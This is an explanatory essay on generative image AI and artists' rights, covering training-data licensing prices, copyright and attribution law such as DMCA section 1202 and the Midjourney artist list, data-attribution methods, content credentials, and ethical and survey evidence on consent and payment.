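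Prices for licensed AI training data vary widely. Paul and Tong (2024) reported in *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*, published by Reuters, that the stock library Freepik had licensed most of its 200 million pictures to two technology companies at 2 to 4 cents per picture. Photobucket, an old photo-hosting site, was discussing 5 cents to $1 per photograph. The data broker Defined.ai said buyers generally paid $1 to $2 per picture and $100 to $300 per hour of longer film. Shutterstock's first agreements with large technology companies were worth $25 million to $50 million each.

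At Freepik's prices, an illustrator's 300 drawings would earn $6 to $12 before the library took its share. At $2 each they would earn $600, which is also the most a two-hour film would earn at Defined.ai's rates. No studio would sell its best-known film for that. These 2024 prices are for ordinary material that a buyer can easily replace. The *Bartz* settlement is no guide to the price of well-known works either, because it concerned piracy.

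Individuals can earn more by making material to order. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Adobe paid people an average of $2.62 per minute, and up to about $7.25, for videos they submitted of everyday actions such as walking. People offered such a deal know what they are agreeing to and can decide whether it is worth their time. An artist whose old drawings are in a stock library usually receives whatever share the library chooses to pay. Basing payments on each work's influence would divide the money differently, but would require a way to measure that influence.

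For the Manga109 dataset, a group at the University of Tokyo got permission directly from the artists behind 109 volumes of Japanese comics, totaling 21,142 pages, to use their work for academic research. The group marked the panels, text, and characters' faces and bodies so that other researchers could train programs to find them. Companies may use only 87 of the volumes, because permission for academic use didn't cover commercial use. Asking each artist was practical at this scale, but LAION-5B has about 277,000 times as many pictures as Manga109 has pages.

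### Rules against AI-generated art

Art platforms differ on whether they accept AI-generated pictures. In late 2022 artists filled ArtStation with protest images because it let users post AI art without labels, and the site removed them. ArtStation now promises in its terms not to use or license members' work to train generative AI, but this doesn't bind outside scrapers. Getty Images stopped accepting generated pictures in 2022, while Adobe's stock library accepts them if sellers label them. Cara, a newer site that some artists moved to from Instagram, bans AI art and adds a "noai" tag to members' posts. The tag is a request that crawlers not use a page for training, but Liu and colleagues found it on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites.

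Comics conventions have become stricter. The art show at San Diego Comic-Con used to accept AI art if it was labelled and not for sale. After artists protested in January 2026, the organisers banned anything made even partly by AI. Dragon Con in Atlanta removed a seller of AI art from its hall in 2025. Such bans protect artists' sales at the event, but they depend on someone recognising that a picture was made with AI or on the exhibitor being honest. A judge can ask for sketches or layered files, which most illustrators can produce. However, a ban on partial use also excludes someone who drew every line by hand and used AI only to fill in the flat colours.

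DC has taken the clearest position among publishers. Its president, Jim Lee, promised in October 2025 that DC would not support AI-generated stories or artwork while he and Anne DePies were in charge. DC also has a commercial reason to avoid AI art, since the U.S. Copyright Office refused to protect the generated pictures in Kashtanova's comic, and a publisher can't stop others from copying pages it doesn't own. But a ban on publishing AI art doesn't stop a publisher from licensing its archive for training, so artists who also want to prevent that need a contract term forbidding it.

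## Credit for the artists whose work was used

Artists may still want credit even if they can't keep their pictures out of a generator and don't expect much money for them. Attribution means naming the person who made a work, and an artist can get it with or without permission and payment. In 1984, *Vanity Fair* licensed and paid for Lynn Goldsmith's portrait of Prince, which Warhol worked from, and credited her for the source photograph. For the 2016 cover, nobody asked her permission, paid her or credited her.

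A credit on that cover would not have replaced the licence, because credit isn't one of the four fair-use factors. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit ruled that a book of 643 trivia questions about the television series *Seinfeld* was not fair use, although its title named the series. An uncredited use can also be lawful. In *Seltzer v. Green Day* (2013), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the band Green Day made fair use of Dereck Seltzer's drawing of a screaming face when it showed an altered version behind its concert performances without asking him.

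Creative Commons licences usually let people share a picture only if they name its maker, so sharing it without the name can infringe copyright. If distributing a model such as CommonCanvas, or a picture it generates, counts as sharing the training pictures, the developer may have to credit a very large number of people.

### Plagiarism and infringement

Plagiarism means presenting somebody else's work or ideas as one's own. Schools, editors and other artists punish it as a breach of professional ethics. Copyright infringement is a breach of law, and enforcement is up to the copyright owner.

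Roy Lichtenstein based his painting *Whaam!* (1963) on a panel Irv Novick drew for a DC war comic, enlarging and changing it. DC isn't known to have sued. Comics artists still complain that Lichtenstein became famous by using panels without naming the artists who drew them, and a licence from DC would not have resolved that complaint.

Plagiarism also covers things that copyright doesn't protect, such as a style or a picture whose copyright has expired. Someone who types an illustrator's name into a generator and exhibits the result as their own invention may be plagiarising without infringing. Conversely, a user who asks for "a masked woman on a wet roof" and unknowingly receives a near-copy of an existing comic panel may infringe by publishing it, but can hardly be blamed for not crediting an artist they have never heard of. The developer knows it used artists' pictures, but usually doesn't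 know which ones influenced the output.

### Where the law gives a right to credit

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to claim authorship of their work and to object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. Lawyers call these moral rights, and authors keep them even after selling the copyright. In France they never expire and the author can't sign them away. In Britain, however, an artist has to assert the right to credit before relying on it, can waive it, and doesn't have it for drawings made for a newspaper or magazine.

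Moral rights apply to a particular work, so a French illustrator could demand credit on a generated picture that recognisably keeps the composition of one of her drawings, but not on one that shares only her palette. Some authors are instead credited with something they didn't make. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court rejected a claim that ChatGPT's attribution of altered lyrics to the songwriters violated personality rights.

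The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 and passed the Visual Artists Rights Act a year later. The Act gives a right to credit only for paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs taken for exhibition. The work must exist in a single copy or in a signed, numbered edition of at most 200. The Act excludes films, books, magazines, electronic publications and works made for hire. An inked page that a freelance artist made on their own account may qualify, but a printed comic or a film still does not.

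Credits in American comics depend mostly on contracts and custom. Bill Finger helped create Batman in 1939, but DC didn't regularly credit him for it until 2015. Trademark law doesn't require credit for artists either. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had re-edited an old television series and sold it under its own name. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods in trademark law means the producer of the physical goods, not the author of their content.

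### Removing an artist's name

An American artist with no right to credit can sometimes sue someone who removes a credit. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects copyright management information, which includes the author's name, a title, a watermark or similar data attached to a work. It prohibits intentionally removing this information, or distributing copies while knowing that someone has removed it. Either act violates the section only if the person also knows, or has reason to know, that it will help or hide an infringement.

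The claim is attractive to illustrators because they don't need to have registered their drawings, and a court can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. If each of 300 drawings counted as one violation, the minimum award would be $750,000.

The illustrators in *Andersen* argued under section 1202 that training is designed to strip the signatures, watermarks and captions from their pictures. Judge Orrick rejected the claim in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). He followed an earlier ruling by Judge Jon Tigar that section 1202 applies only if the copy without the information is identical to the original, and the illustrators hadn't alleged that any output was identical to one of their works. Orrick acknowledged that the question was unsettled. A Texas court had found no such requirement in the statute and thought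 a substantially similar copy could be enough.

Tigar ruled in a suit that programmers brought against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding tool Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the licence and author's name. On appeal, the publishers' association STM, the Authors Guild and others filed a brief supporting the programmers. They argued that requiring copies to be identical conflicts with the statute's wording and with international treaties. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), two digital rights groups, filed a brief opposing a broad reading of the statute. Summarising its position, the EFF said that Congress had created no new right of attribution.

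The Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026) wrote for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work. This moves the dispute away from how closely the output matches. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported the defendants, points out in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the information.

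The court's reading suits the word "remove" better than a test of identity does. If a magazine crops the signature off an illustrator's drawing and warms the colours, the result isn't identical, but the magazine has plainly removed a name from a copy. When a generator produces a near-copy from its weights, there may be no signed copy at that moment to remove the name from. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, describes section 1202 more broadly, as a requirement to copy the information along with the work. That reading would help illustrators much more, but it comes close to a general right to credit, which Congress otherwise gave only for a few kinds of art.

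The ruling leaves open what happens before training, because the programmers had forfeited their "input" theory and the court refused to consider it. Developers of image tools may face more legal risk here than developers of coding tools. A developer that crops signatures out of pictures, or replaces a caption naming the artist with one written by another model, may be removing information from an existing copy. The artist would still have to prove intent and a link to infringement. Judge Chhabria rejected a similar claim in *Kadrey* because he had found that the training was fair use, so there was no infringement to hide.

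The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet are suing OpenAI for removing authors' names and titles from articles before training. A judge had dismissed their case for lack of a concrete injury, but Faisal (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* that the Second Circuit revived it by two votes to one on 4 December 2026. The decision lets the publishers sue but doesn't address whether OpenAI broke the law. The Ninth Circuit also let the programmers bring their claim, then rejected it, so the two courts don't yet disagree.

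Other claims are unresolved. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from art used for training, but let the artist try again. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that within a day of the GitHub decision, Anthropic cited it against music publishers. No ruling on that argument is known.

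### Midjourney's list of artists

Five of the illustrators in *Andersen*, Sarah Andersen, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye, Karla Ortiz and Grzegorz Rutkowski, also complain that Midjourney used their names. According to their complaint, Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of about 4,700 artists on Discord, the chat platform where people used the generator, and promoted it as showing the styles the product could produce. They say the company also displayed pictures that users had made with the artists' names in its online showcase. *Artificial Intelligence and Artists Intellectual Property* adds that Midjourney's tips for users had recommended "invoking unique artists to get a unique style", with Rutkowski as an example. The company removed the advice two weeks after the first complaint.

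The artists' first claim is false endorsement, a part of trademark law. They must show that consumers would probably think the artists approved of Midjourney. Midjourney answered that the list was accurate, since its product did recognise those artists, and that the names came from Wikipedia and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Judge Orrick let the claim continue in 2024 because the list and the showcase together made confusion plausible.

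A list of 4,700 names seems unlikely to persuade many people that all the artists had agreed to take part, especially if it includes artists who are long dead. The showcase is better evidence because it shows visitors a finished picture beside a living artist's name. Under *Dastar*, the artists can complain that Midjourney used their names to sell its product, but not that it failed to credit them as the source of what the model learned.

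For their second claim, over trade dress, the artists had to describe the look that buyers associate with each of them. Andersen's description is the most specific: a simple black-and-white comic about a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. Rutkowski's description, "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style", would fit many other painters. Orrick thought some of the elements were vague on their own but sufficient at that stage when read with the pictures and the list. Andersen's description is strong partly because it describes a character, which copyright can already protect. Rutkowski's case is much closer to a pure claim over style, so he will find it harder to show that buyers connect the look only with him. PayAuthors lists the trademark claims against Midjourney as still active in October 2026.

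### Estimating which training pictures mattered

A prompt that names an artist shows what the user wanted, but not which pictures the model relied on. Data attribution tries to identify those pictures by calculation. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a group of training pictures as influential for an output if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer reproduce that output.

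Nobody can search for such a group directly, because testing each guess would require training a new model. Older methods called influence functions estimate each training picture's effect from the finished model, using the direction in which the picture pushes the weights. For image generators, these methods did worse than searching for training pictures that look like the output.

Wang and colleagues reverse the problem. They make the model forget the output and then check which training pictures it has forgotten along with it:

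θ′ = θ + a · F⁻¹ · ∇L(output, θ)

influence(z) = L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and L is its error in predicting the noise, as in training. ∇L(output, θ) is the change of weights that raises the error on the output fastest, and a sets the step size. F measures how much other pictures depend on each weight. Dividing by F protects the weights they depend on most, since a model that simply unlearns the output also loses unrelated things. The second line compares the error on a training picture z before and after the weights change.

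Suppose the output shows the masked heroine at a harbour. If making the model unlearn that output raises its error on the rooftop panel from 0.120 to 0.138, the panel's score is the increase, 0.018. If the error on a photograph of a sofa rises from 0.120 to 0.121, the photograph's score is 0.001. The panel therefore ranks well above the photograph, but neither score is the percentage of the output that came from that image.

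To test the ranking, the researchers used a model small enough to retrain, built on about 118,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. They removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked pictures (at most 3.4% of the collection), trained a new model on the rest and checked how badly it failed to reproduce the output. They also used an existing benchmark of models fine-tuned on chosen pictures, and a good method should rank those pictures highly for the models' outputs. The unlearning method beat earlier ones in both tests.

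These are good tests, but they use everyday photographs, which are an easier subject than comics, where dozens of artists may have drawn the same character. Researchers also can't yet rely on theory to choose the best method. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that calculations with no theoretical justification sometimes outperformed the justified ones on diffusion models.

Unlearning is also slow, since it has to measure the error on the training pictures again for every output. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) replaces most of that work with a search. A second model, trained on the slow method's results, turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that influential pictures have numbers close to the output's. A search then takes seconds, 2,500 to 400,000 times faster than earlier methods, and it worked on both Stable Diffusion and the small model. But the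 search can repeat mistakes in the method it learned from, and retraining Stable Diffusion to check one output would be far too expensive.

### Could influence decide who gets paid?

If a developer could measure how much each picture influenced an output, it could divide royalties by influence instead of letting a stock library choose the shares. Suppose a user pays 5 cents for a picture and the developer puts 1 cent into a fund for artists. A comic panel credited with 2% of the influence would earn 0.02 cents, or $200 if it had the same influence on a million outputs.

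The 2% is easy to calculate but doubtful, because the retraining test shows that a group of pictures mattered together, not how much each one contributed. Scores can also be negative, and the developer would have to decide what a negative share means.

Very small scores are a bigger problem. Imagine that 500 pictures score 0.02 each, a total of 10, while two billion others score 0.0000001 each, a total of 200. The artists behind the top 500 receive all the money if the developer pays only them, but less than 5% if it pays everyone in proportion to their scores. No existing test can tell a true score of 0.0000001 from zero, so the choice depends more on policy than on measurement.

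Duplicates also make credit hard to measure. If two websites post the same panel, removing one copy may change the model very little, because it still learns from the other. Measured one at a time, both copies seem to contribute almost nothing. In 2024, Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed a method based on the Shapley value from game theory. It averages what each owner's pictures add to every possible combination of the other owners' pictures, so two owners of identical pictures would split the credit equally. The exact calculation needs a model for every combination of owners. Ten owners already make 1,024 combinations, so a developer would have to group the owners or estimate the result from a sample.

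For now, influence scores could support payments to a small number of large licensors, or bonuses on top of a flat fee, if an independent body can check the calculation. The scores are too uncertain to decide whether an individual illustrator receives $2 or $200. They also don't measure copying, since a photograph of wet roof tiles may strongly influence the rooftop picture without contributing any protected expression.

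### Recording the reference image

When a user supplies a reference image, the software can record which image it was, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. The best-known standard for such records is C2PA, from a coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The records are publicly called content credentials.

A generator that fully uses the standard would proceed roughly as follows:

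1. It lists the reference image as an "ingredient", with a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. It can add a title and a thumbnail.
2. It notes that the ingredient served as input to an AI model, and marks the result as generated.
3. It calculates a hash of the output and signs the whole record with the company's cryptographic key.

If the publisher attached its own credentials to the panel, the new record can include them, along with the artist's name. Anyone with suitable software can then see where the output came from and whether someone has altered the file since.

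The signature proves who made the record, but not that the record is true or complete. A tool can sign an output without listing the reference image. If the user uploads a screenshot of the panel, the record lists the ingredient as an anonymous file. The record also contains nothing about the training pictures that influenced the output.

Records are easily lost because they are normally stored in the file as metadata. A screenshot doesn't copy them, and many websites discard them when they compress an uploaded picture. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with content credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. Companies can add an invisible watermark or keep a digital fingerprint of the picture, so that software can find the lost record in a database. This works only if the company maintains the database and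 the watermark survives editing.

### One picture made from a named panel

Suppose a user downloads the rooftop panel from the publisher's website and uploads it to a generator. In the prompt, the user names the heroine and the staff artist who drew her, and asks for the same pose on a frozen harbour. The output keeps the crouch, the cracked mask and much of the ink work. The training collection contained 40 copies of the panel and thousands of pieces of fan art.

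| Method | Who or what gets credit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rights, for example in France | The staff artist, for the expression that survives | Gives the artist a claim, but doesn't put a name on the picture |
| Section 1202 | Nobody | Only punishes somebody who removes a credit |
| The prompt | The artist and the heroine | The user may name the wrong artist, or none |
| Data attribution | The 40 copies, fan art and perhaps other artists' rooftops | Scores training pictures, so it misses the upload itself |
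| Content credentials | The uploaded file, and the artist if its record names one | Fails if the record is missing |

Data attribution could be especially misleading here. The uploaded panel determined the pose and the mask, but the method measures only the panel's role in training. If the developer had never trained on the panel, the artist would receive no score, even though the output follows the drawing closely.

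Content credentials work better for the upload, but they identify a file rather than everyone who contributed to it. In a commercial comic, different people may have written, pencilled, inked and coloured the scene, and someone else may have designed the heroine years earlier. A record that names only the publisher, as the owner, leaves all of these people uncredited.

A user who uploads a comic panel to an image generator knows which panel they used, so they could add a caption saying that the picture is based on it and naming the artist, the issue and the generator. The credit would survive a screenshot if it were part of the image. The publisher could still sue over the picture, because it never gave permission. A user who only typed a prompt that didn't name the artist could not write such a credit. In practice, only the developer would have the weights and training pictures needed to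 look for the artist's influence.

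## Whether unpermitted use is wrong even where it is lawful

Even if American courts decide that training an image generator is fair use, an artist can still object that the developer should have asked permission. Reading a friend's diary wrongs the friend, even though it may be legal. Moral arguments also matter to legislators, who are still choosing between opt-out, opt-in and compulsory payment.

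### Two artists who saw their work imitated

Sarah Andersen's webcomic had hostile imitators before image generators existed. Andersen recounts in *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* (2022) that users of the message board 4chan began editing her strips in late 2016 to promote neo-Nazi ideas. Some readers believed she had made the edited strips, and somebody turned her handwriting into a typeface. Each forgery took time to make, so she could keep ahead of them. In October 2022, a fan sent her a picture made by typing her name into a generator. When she tried it herself, the result had her character's black fringe, wide eyes and striped shirt. She felt violated because the generators could produce several such pictures in seconds, though none she tried could yet threaten her career.

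Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, learned from an email that a stranger had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her pictures and published the model under her name. Baio (2022) interviewed both of them for *Invasive Diffusion*. The stranger, Ogbogu Kalu, was an engineering student who wanted to make comics and knew drawing them himself would take years. The training cost him less than $2. Mengert called the model invasive and said she would have refused permission. She also thought it picked up her brush textures but missed the expressions and characters she was proudest of, so people were using her name for pictures she didn't recognise as hers.

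Kalu thought the training was legal and that nobody can own a style. But when Baio asked whether the artist should have a say, Kalu hesitated and conceded that his model "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". After hearing how Mengert felt, he took her name off the model and added a note that she wasn't involved. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comics artist James Daly III.

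### Taking work without asking

Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, defends the protesters who call training on scraped pictures theft. The part of the argument about consent has three premises:

1. An artist who posts a picture accepts some uses of it, such as other artists learning from it, but not every use.
2. Most artists who posted pictures before image generators became popular had no idea that developers would train on them.
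3. Using people's work in a way they haven't accepted, without asking, shows disrespect for their right to decide.

Goetze compares AI training to social media companies' use of personal details. People share these details to stay in touch with friends, and may reasonably object when a company uses them to target advertisements. Artists also have unwritten rules about how others may use their work. A participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* likened scraping to tracing, which means copying another fan artist's drawing without permission or credit. Fan artists condemn tracing even though they routinely borrow characters from films and comics.

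The premise about disrespect is too broad. A critic may print a panel in a hostile review, and a historian may count how often women speak in a publisher's comics, whether or not the artist likes it. Otherwise artists could control what people say about their work. Goetze's defenders can reply that critics who needed permission couldn't write honestly, whereas developers can get permission and still build a generator, as some companies have done by training on licensed pictures. The duty to ask would then apply only where asking wouldn't defeat the purpose of the use and the use could harm the artist. Commercial image generators meet both conditions, but a researcher who analyses millions of pictures and releases only statistics probably doesn't.

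The premise that artists had not heard of AI training is also becoming less true, since anyone who posts a drawing in 2026 probably has. But artists can know about the practice without agreeing to it, especially if they need a platform to find clients. Bozenhard (2026) points out in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* that Meta trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and that users in many countries have no practical way to opt out.

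### Profiting from artists' labour and then competing with it

Goetze quotes a digital artist who imagines robots that harvest a farmer's wheat without consent and deliver it to bakers. The bakers may work hard and the bread may be good, but nobody has paid the farmer. Goetze supports this with John Locke's theory of property, in which people own their labour and therefore what they make with it. On this view, the developer of an image generator does wrong because the generator couldn't exist without artists' labour, the developer pays nothing for that labour, and the generator then takes customers from the same artists.

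One objection to calling unpermitted use wrong is that copying an artist's drawings, unlike taking a farmer's wheat, leaves the owner with everything they had. Another is that people profit from each other's work all the time without owing anything. A restaurant beside a popular theatre gets customers from the shows but doesn't pay the actors. Craig (2025), in *The AI Copyright Trap*, calls it a fallacy to infer a property right merely from something's value.

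An image generator competes with the artists whose work it uses, whereas a restaurant that gains customers from a nearby theatre doesn't compete with the theatre. This makes the artists' complaint much stronger. But an illustrator who learned from another artist's drawings may also compete for the same clients without paying that artist. The argument from artists' labour therefore works only if training differs from human learning in a morally relevant way.

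This argument is also stronger for some models than for others. Kalu's model got its style from Mengert's 32 pictures, but no single illustrator matters much to a large general model, so in that case the claim belongs more naturally to artists as a group.

Goetze goes further and argues that royalties would not end the injustice, because the speed and scale of generators would still deprive artists of opportunities to earn a living. That may be true, and the studies of freelance work give it some support. But a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would do the same damage, so this is an objection to automating art, with or without permission.

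### Turning an artist's manner into a product

Andersen describes her way of drawing as the result of her education, the comics she read as a child and many small choices. A generator lets anyone imitate it by typing her name. Copyright usually doesn't protect style, so for most artists this complaint is moral rather than legal. Andersen worries about losing control because of her experience with the forged strips. With a good enough generator, a troll would need little time and no drawing skill.

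Artists have always imitated each other. The striped shirt that Andersen's character wears is a tribute to the newspaper comic *Calvin and Hobbes*. If imitation alone were wrong, many comics artists would have done wrong. Andersen replies that people who copy her can't help adding something of their own. That is often true, but a skilled human forger can come very close to the original.

A narrower complaint about the use of artists' names is easier to defend. Mengert said she would have felt some distance from a model that didn't carry her name. Other illustrators may imitate her brushwork, but they shouldn't open a shop called "Hollie Mengert Pictures". A company that advertises a generator by listing living artists does something similar. A rule against using names this way would not stop anyone from learning to draw. The Ghibli-style portraits are a harder case, because the people who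 generated them named a studio whose look many people had created together.

Some artists are less troubled by unpermitted use. An illustrator interviewed in The Markup's *What Happens When Your Art Is Used to Train AI* (2024) joked that they hoped AI wouldn't make much money from a style that had never earned its owner much.

### Is training like a student's learning?

In mid-2025 President Trump said that paying for every copyrighted work used in training was "not doable", and compared training to reading a book. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites the remark as typical of one side of the debate. The main moral defence of training relies on this comparison: people may learn from pictures without permission, training is a similar kind of learning, so developers may train without permission. The difficulty of paying everyone is a separate argument, which might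 excuse a developer who tried to ask for permission and failed, but doesn't show that permission is unnecessary.

To test the comparison, suppose that a student, without asking permission, studies 300 animal drawings that an illustrator has posted online. She then sells 50 pictures a year in a similar style under her own name, without copying any particular drawing. Few artists would say she had done anything wrong.

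Suppose first that Ines can finish a picture in one second but still sells only 50 a year. The illustrator may lose a few urgent jobs to her, but Ines has done nothing worse than before.

Now suppose Ines works at normal speed, but a school teaches the illustrator's style to 10,000 students like her. Together they sell 500,000 pictures a year, and the illustrator loses nearly every client. It would be strange to blame any one student. The school is more open to criticism, because it chose the drawings and could foresee the result. Artists let students learn from them partly because a single student does them little harm. If schools did this routinely, many artists would stop posting their work, so the custom that allows Ines to learn doesn't obviously cover the school.

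If the original Ines had an exact memory, she could redraw any of the 300 pictures line for line. Having that memory wouldn't be wrong, but selling a redrawn fox as her own would be, and she would have to take care not to do it by accident. With a generator, the developer has that duty. Exact recall gives developers a reason to check outputs, but it isn't a good reason to object to all training, because models are known to memorise only a small share of their training pictures.

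Finally, if an agency kept all the money from Ines's 50 pictures, that would be unfair to Ines, but the illustrator would lose just as many clients if Ines gave the pictures away. Profit matters mainly in deciding who should pay, because a company with millions of subscribers can afford to compensate artists much more easily than a student like Kalu can.

Scale therefore matters most, and the comparison with a single student leaves it out. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, argue that scale justifies giving copyright holders a new right over AI training, which they call a "learnright". The right would cover only machines, so students such as Ines could go on learning as before.

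Other philosophers focus on the fact that Ines is a person. Bozenhard discusses an argument by James McIntyre that people have a right to freedom of thought, which normally outweighs any right an artist might have to stop them learning. A model has no such right. Bozenhard adds that human artists can explain what they took from others and accept praise or blame for it, whereas a model can't.

These differences don't make training wrong by themselves. A scanner has no freedom of thought and can't accept blame, but using one to count the panels in a comic does no harm. The developer and the user can also answer for what they do. But the argument from freedom of thought does remove one objection to restricting training, because forbidding a company to train on a picture wouldn't interfere with anyone's mind the way forbidding Ines to learn from it would.

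### Free culture and the danger of stronger ownership

Supporters of free culture have a better argument than the comparison with students. They say that all new art reuses older art, that permission is expensive to get, and that a wider right to refuse would mostly help those who already own a lot. The philosopher Silk (2025) imagines a future in which fewer people make a living from art but more people make it for themselves, and doubts that art as a whole would be worse off. Kalu hoped for something like this when he wanted to make comics. Silk accepts that working artists may deserve compensation or protection, but warns against expanding copyright too far.

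Craig argues that wider copyright would satisfy a few powerful interests and harm the weaker creators who are most attracted to it. EFF warns that a few companies could use control over training data to hold back competitors. Some critics of the AI industry agree. Clarissou thinks it is legitimate to criticise how the technology fits into systems of exploitation, but objects when artists defend their work as private property.

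Copyhype replies that AI companies already pay engineers, chip makers and electricity suppliers, and nobody says these payments threaten competition. It asks why only authors should have no right to negotiate. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks payment itself is illegitimate, but it doesn't address Craig's worry about who would end up with the right, since a publisher could demand it as a condition of hiring an artist.

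The free-culture argument is strongest against a new property right that companies can buy. It is weaker against a personal right to refuse, which artists can't sell, though an employer might still press them to waive it. Unrestricted training also doesn't necessarily favour small creators, because the companies with the most computing power can gain the most from free pictures.

### When the owner agrees and the artist doesn't

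Mengert had made some of the 32 pictures for Disney and Penguin Random House, which owned them, so she couldn't have given Kalu permission to use those. A company can also give permission for a use that the artists object to.

Suppose the publisher of the masked heroine licenses her to the developer of a video generator for $1 million. Twelve staff artists have drawn her over the past 20 years. The publisher doesn't ask them or share the fee with them. The developer has all the permission the law requires, and it can reasonably say that the artists agreed, when they took the job, to let the publisher make such decisions.

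An artist who signed a contract in 2006 probably expected the publisher to make films and toys, but not a generator that could draw the next issue. The publisher could answer that contracts often cover uses nobody foresaw, and that it paid the artists' wages without knowing whether the heroine would succeed. That answer is fair for a film, which may bring the artists more work, but less convincing for a generator that may replace them. Even if the artists consented through their contracts, they can still complain that someone is using their labour to compete with them.

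If every artist had a veto, one could block a deal that the other eleven wanted. A collective agreement seems fairer. If it gave the artists 30% of the fee, each would receive $25,000. It could also let an artist who objects on principle keep their own pages out of the training set, although the heroine would still be in it.

### What artists and the public think

The argument from consent depends on which uses artists accept. Surveys can show this, though they can't settle what is right. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 99% disliked generative AI, 85% never used it in their work and 80% believed they were competing with it. The researchers checked that the people they recruited online were artists, but they found most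 participants through one author's social networks and told them the survey was about effects on the workplace. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views.

The results were very different in Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan. Only 10% were what Adobe calls "deliberate skeptics". Adobe sells an image generator, and its survey left out people who said they weren't at all familiar with AI. Illustrators were among the most cautious, but the survey also covered photographers, video makers and graphic designers.

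Many of Adobe's respondents who found AI useful still cared about consent. The largest group, 41% of the sample, was open to AI but not fully convinced. In this group, 86% said AI had been good for their work, but 92% thought it shouldn't train on artists' work without consent. Among illustrators and artists of all views, 48% strongly agreed with that statement, compared with 32% of video professionals.

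Artists disagree more about ownership and money. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports answers from about 250 artists to each of several questions. 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, while 46% saw AI art models as a positive development for art. 44% said AI-generated art in their style should be their property, and 36% said it should not. About a third chose a flat fee or a share of revenue or profit as fair compensation, 22% wanted no payment as long as nobody used the work for profit, and 20% would donate their work freely.

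Members of the public also tend to oppose training without permission, but the size of the majority depends on the survey. In 2025, Loakman and Lin asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026). Among the public respondents, 90% were against it and 4% were in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners. The researchers recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the 90% isn't a reliable estimate for any country.

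YouGov (2024) asked a much larger sample of 12,841 American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". 44% said they should not, 20% said they should, and 36% took neither side. The question didn't mention consent, which may partly explain the lower opposition.

Paying creators seems to be popular too. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports a YouGov poll of 2,221 British adults, commissioned by a publisher, in which 67% said companies should pay creators for the content they have used and 9% said they should not. In Australia, Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* found that a majority support a fair deal for creators, paid for by the companies that profit rather than by taxpayers.

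### What consent, payment and credit would each put right

People often demand consent, payment and credit together. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 creative workers about the part each should play in AI training. In a survey of 13,574 members of a British writers' collecting society, reported in Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, large majorities made all three a condition of training on their work: 96% wanted fair payment, 91% permission and 87% credit. No comparable figures for visual artists are known. The three remedies address different complaints:

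| Remedy | What it puts right | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Developers use pictures against the artist's wishes | Generators trained on other people's pictures still compete with the artist |
| Payment | Developers profit from labour they didn't pay for | Artists who object on principle still can't refuse |
| Credit | Viewers don't know whose work a picture draws on | The artist may lose income, or dislike the association |

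Credit without consent can make things worse. Kalu told Baio that he had put Mengert's name on the model because he didn't want to hide her influence, but the use of her name upset her most. Payment wouldn't have helped much either, since she would have refused permission.

An illustrator who is happy to license drawings may mainly want payment, while an artist who works for a publisher may care more about having a say in the next contract. If developers have already trained a model on an artist's pictures, it is too late to ask permission unless they train a new model without those pictures, but they can still pay the artist.
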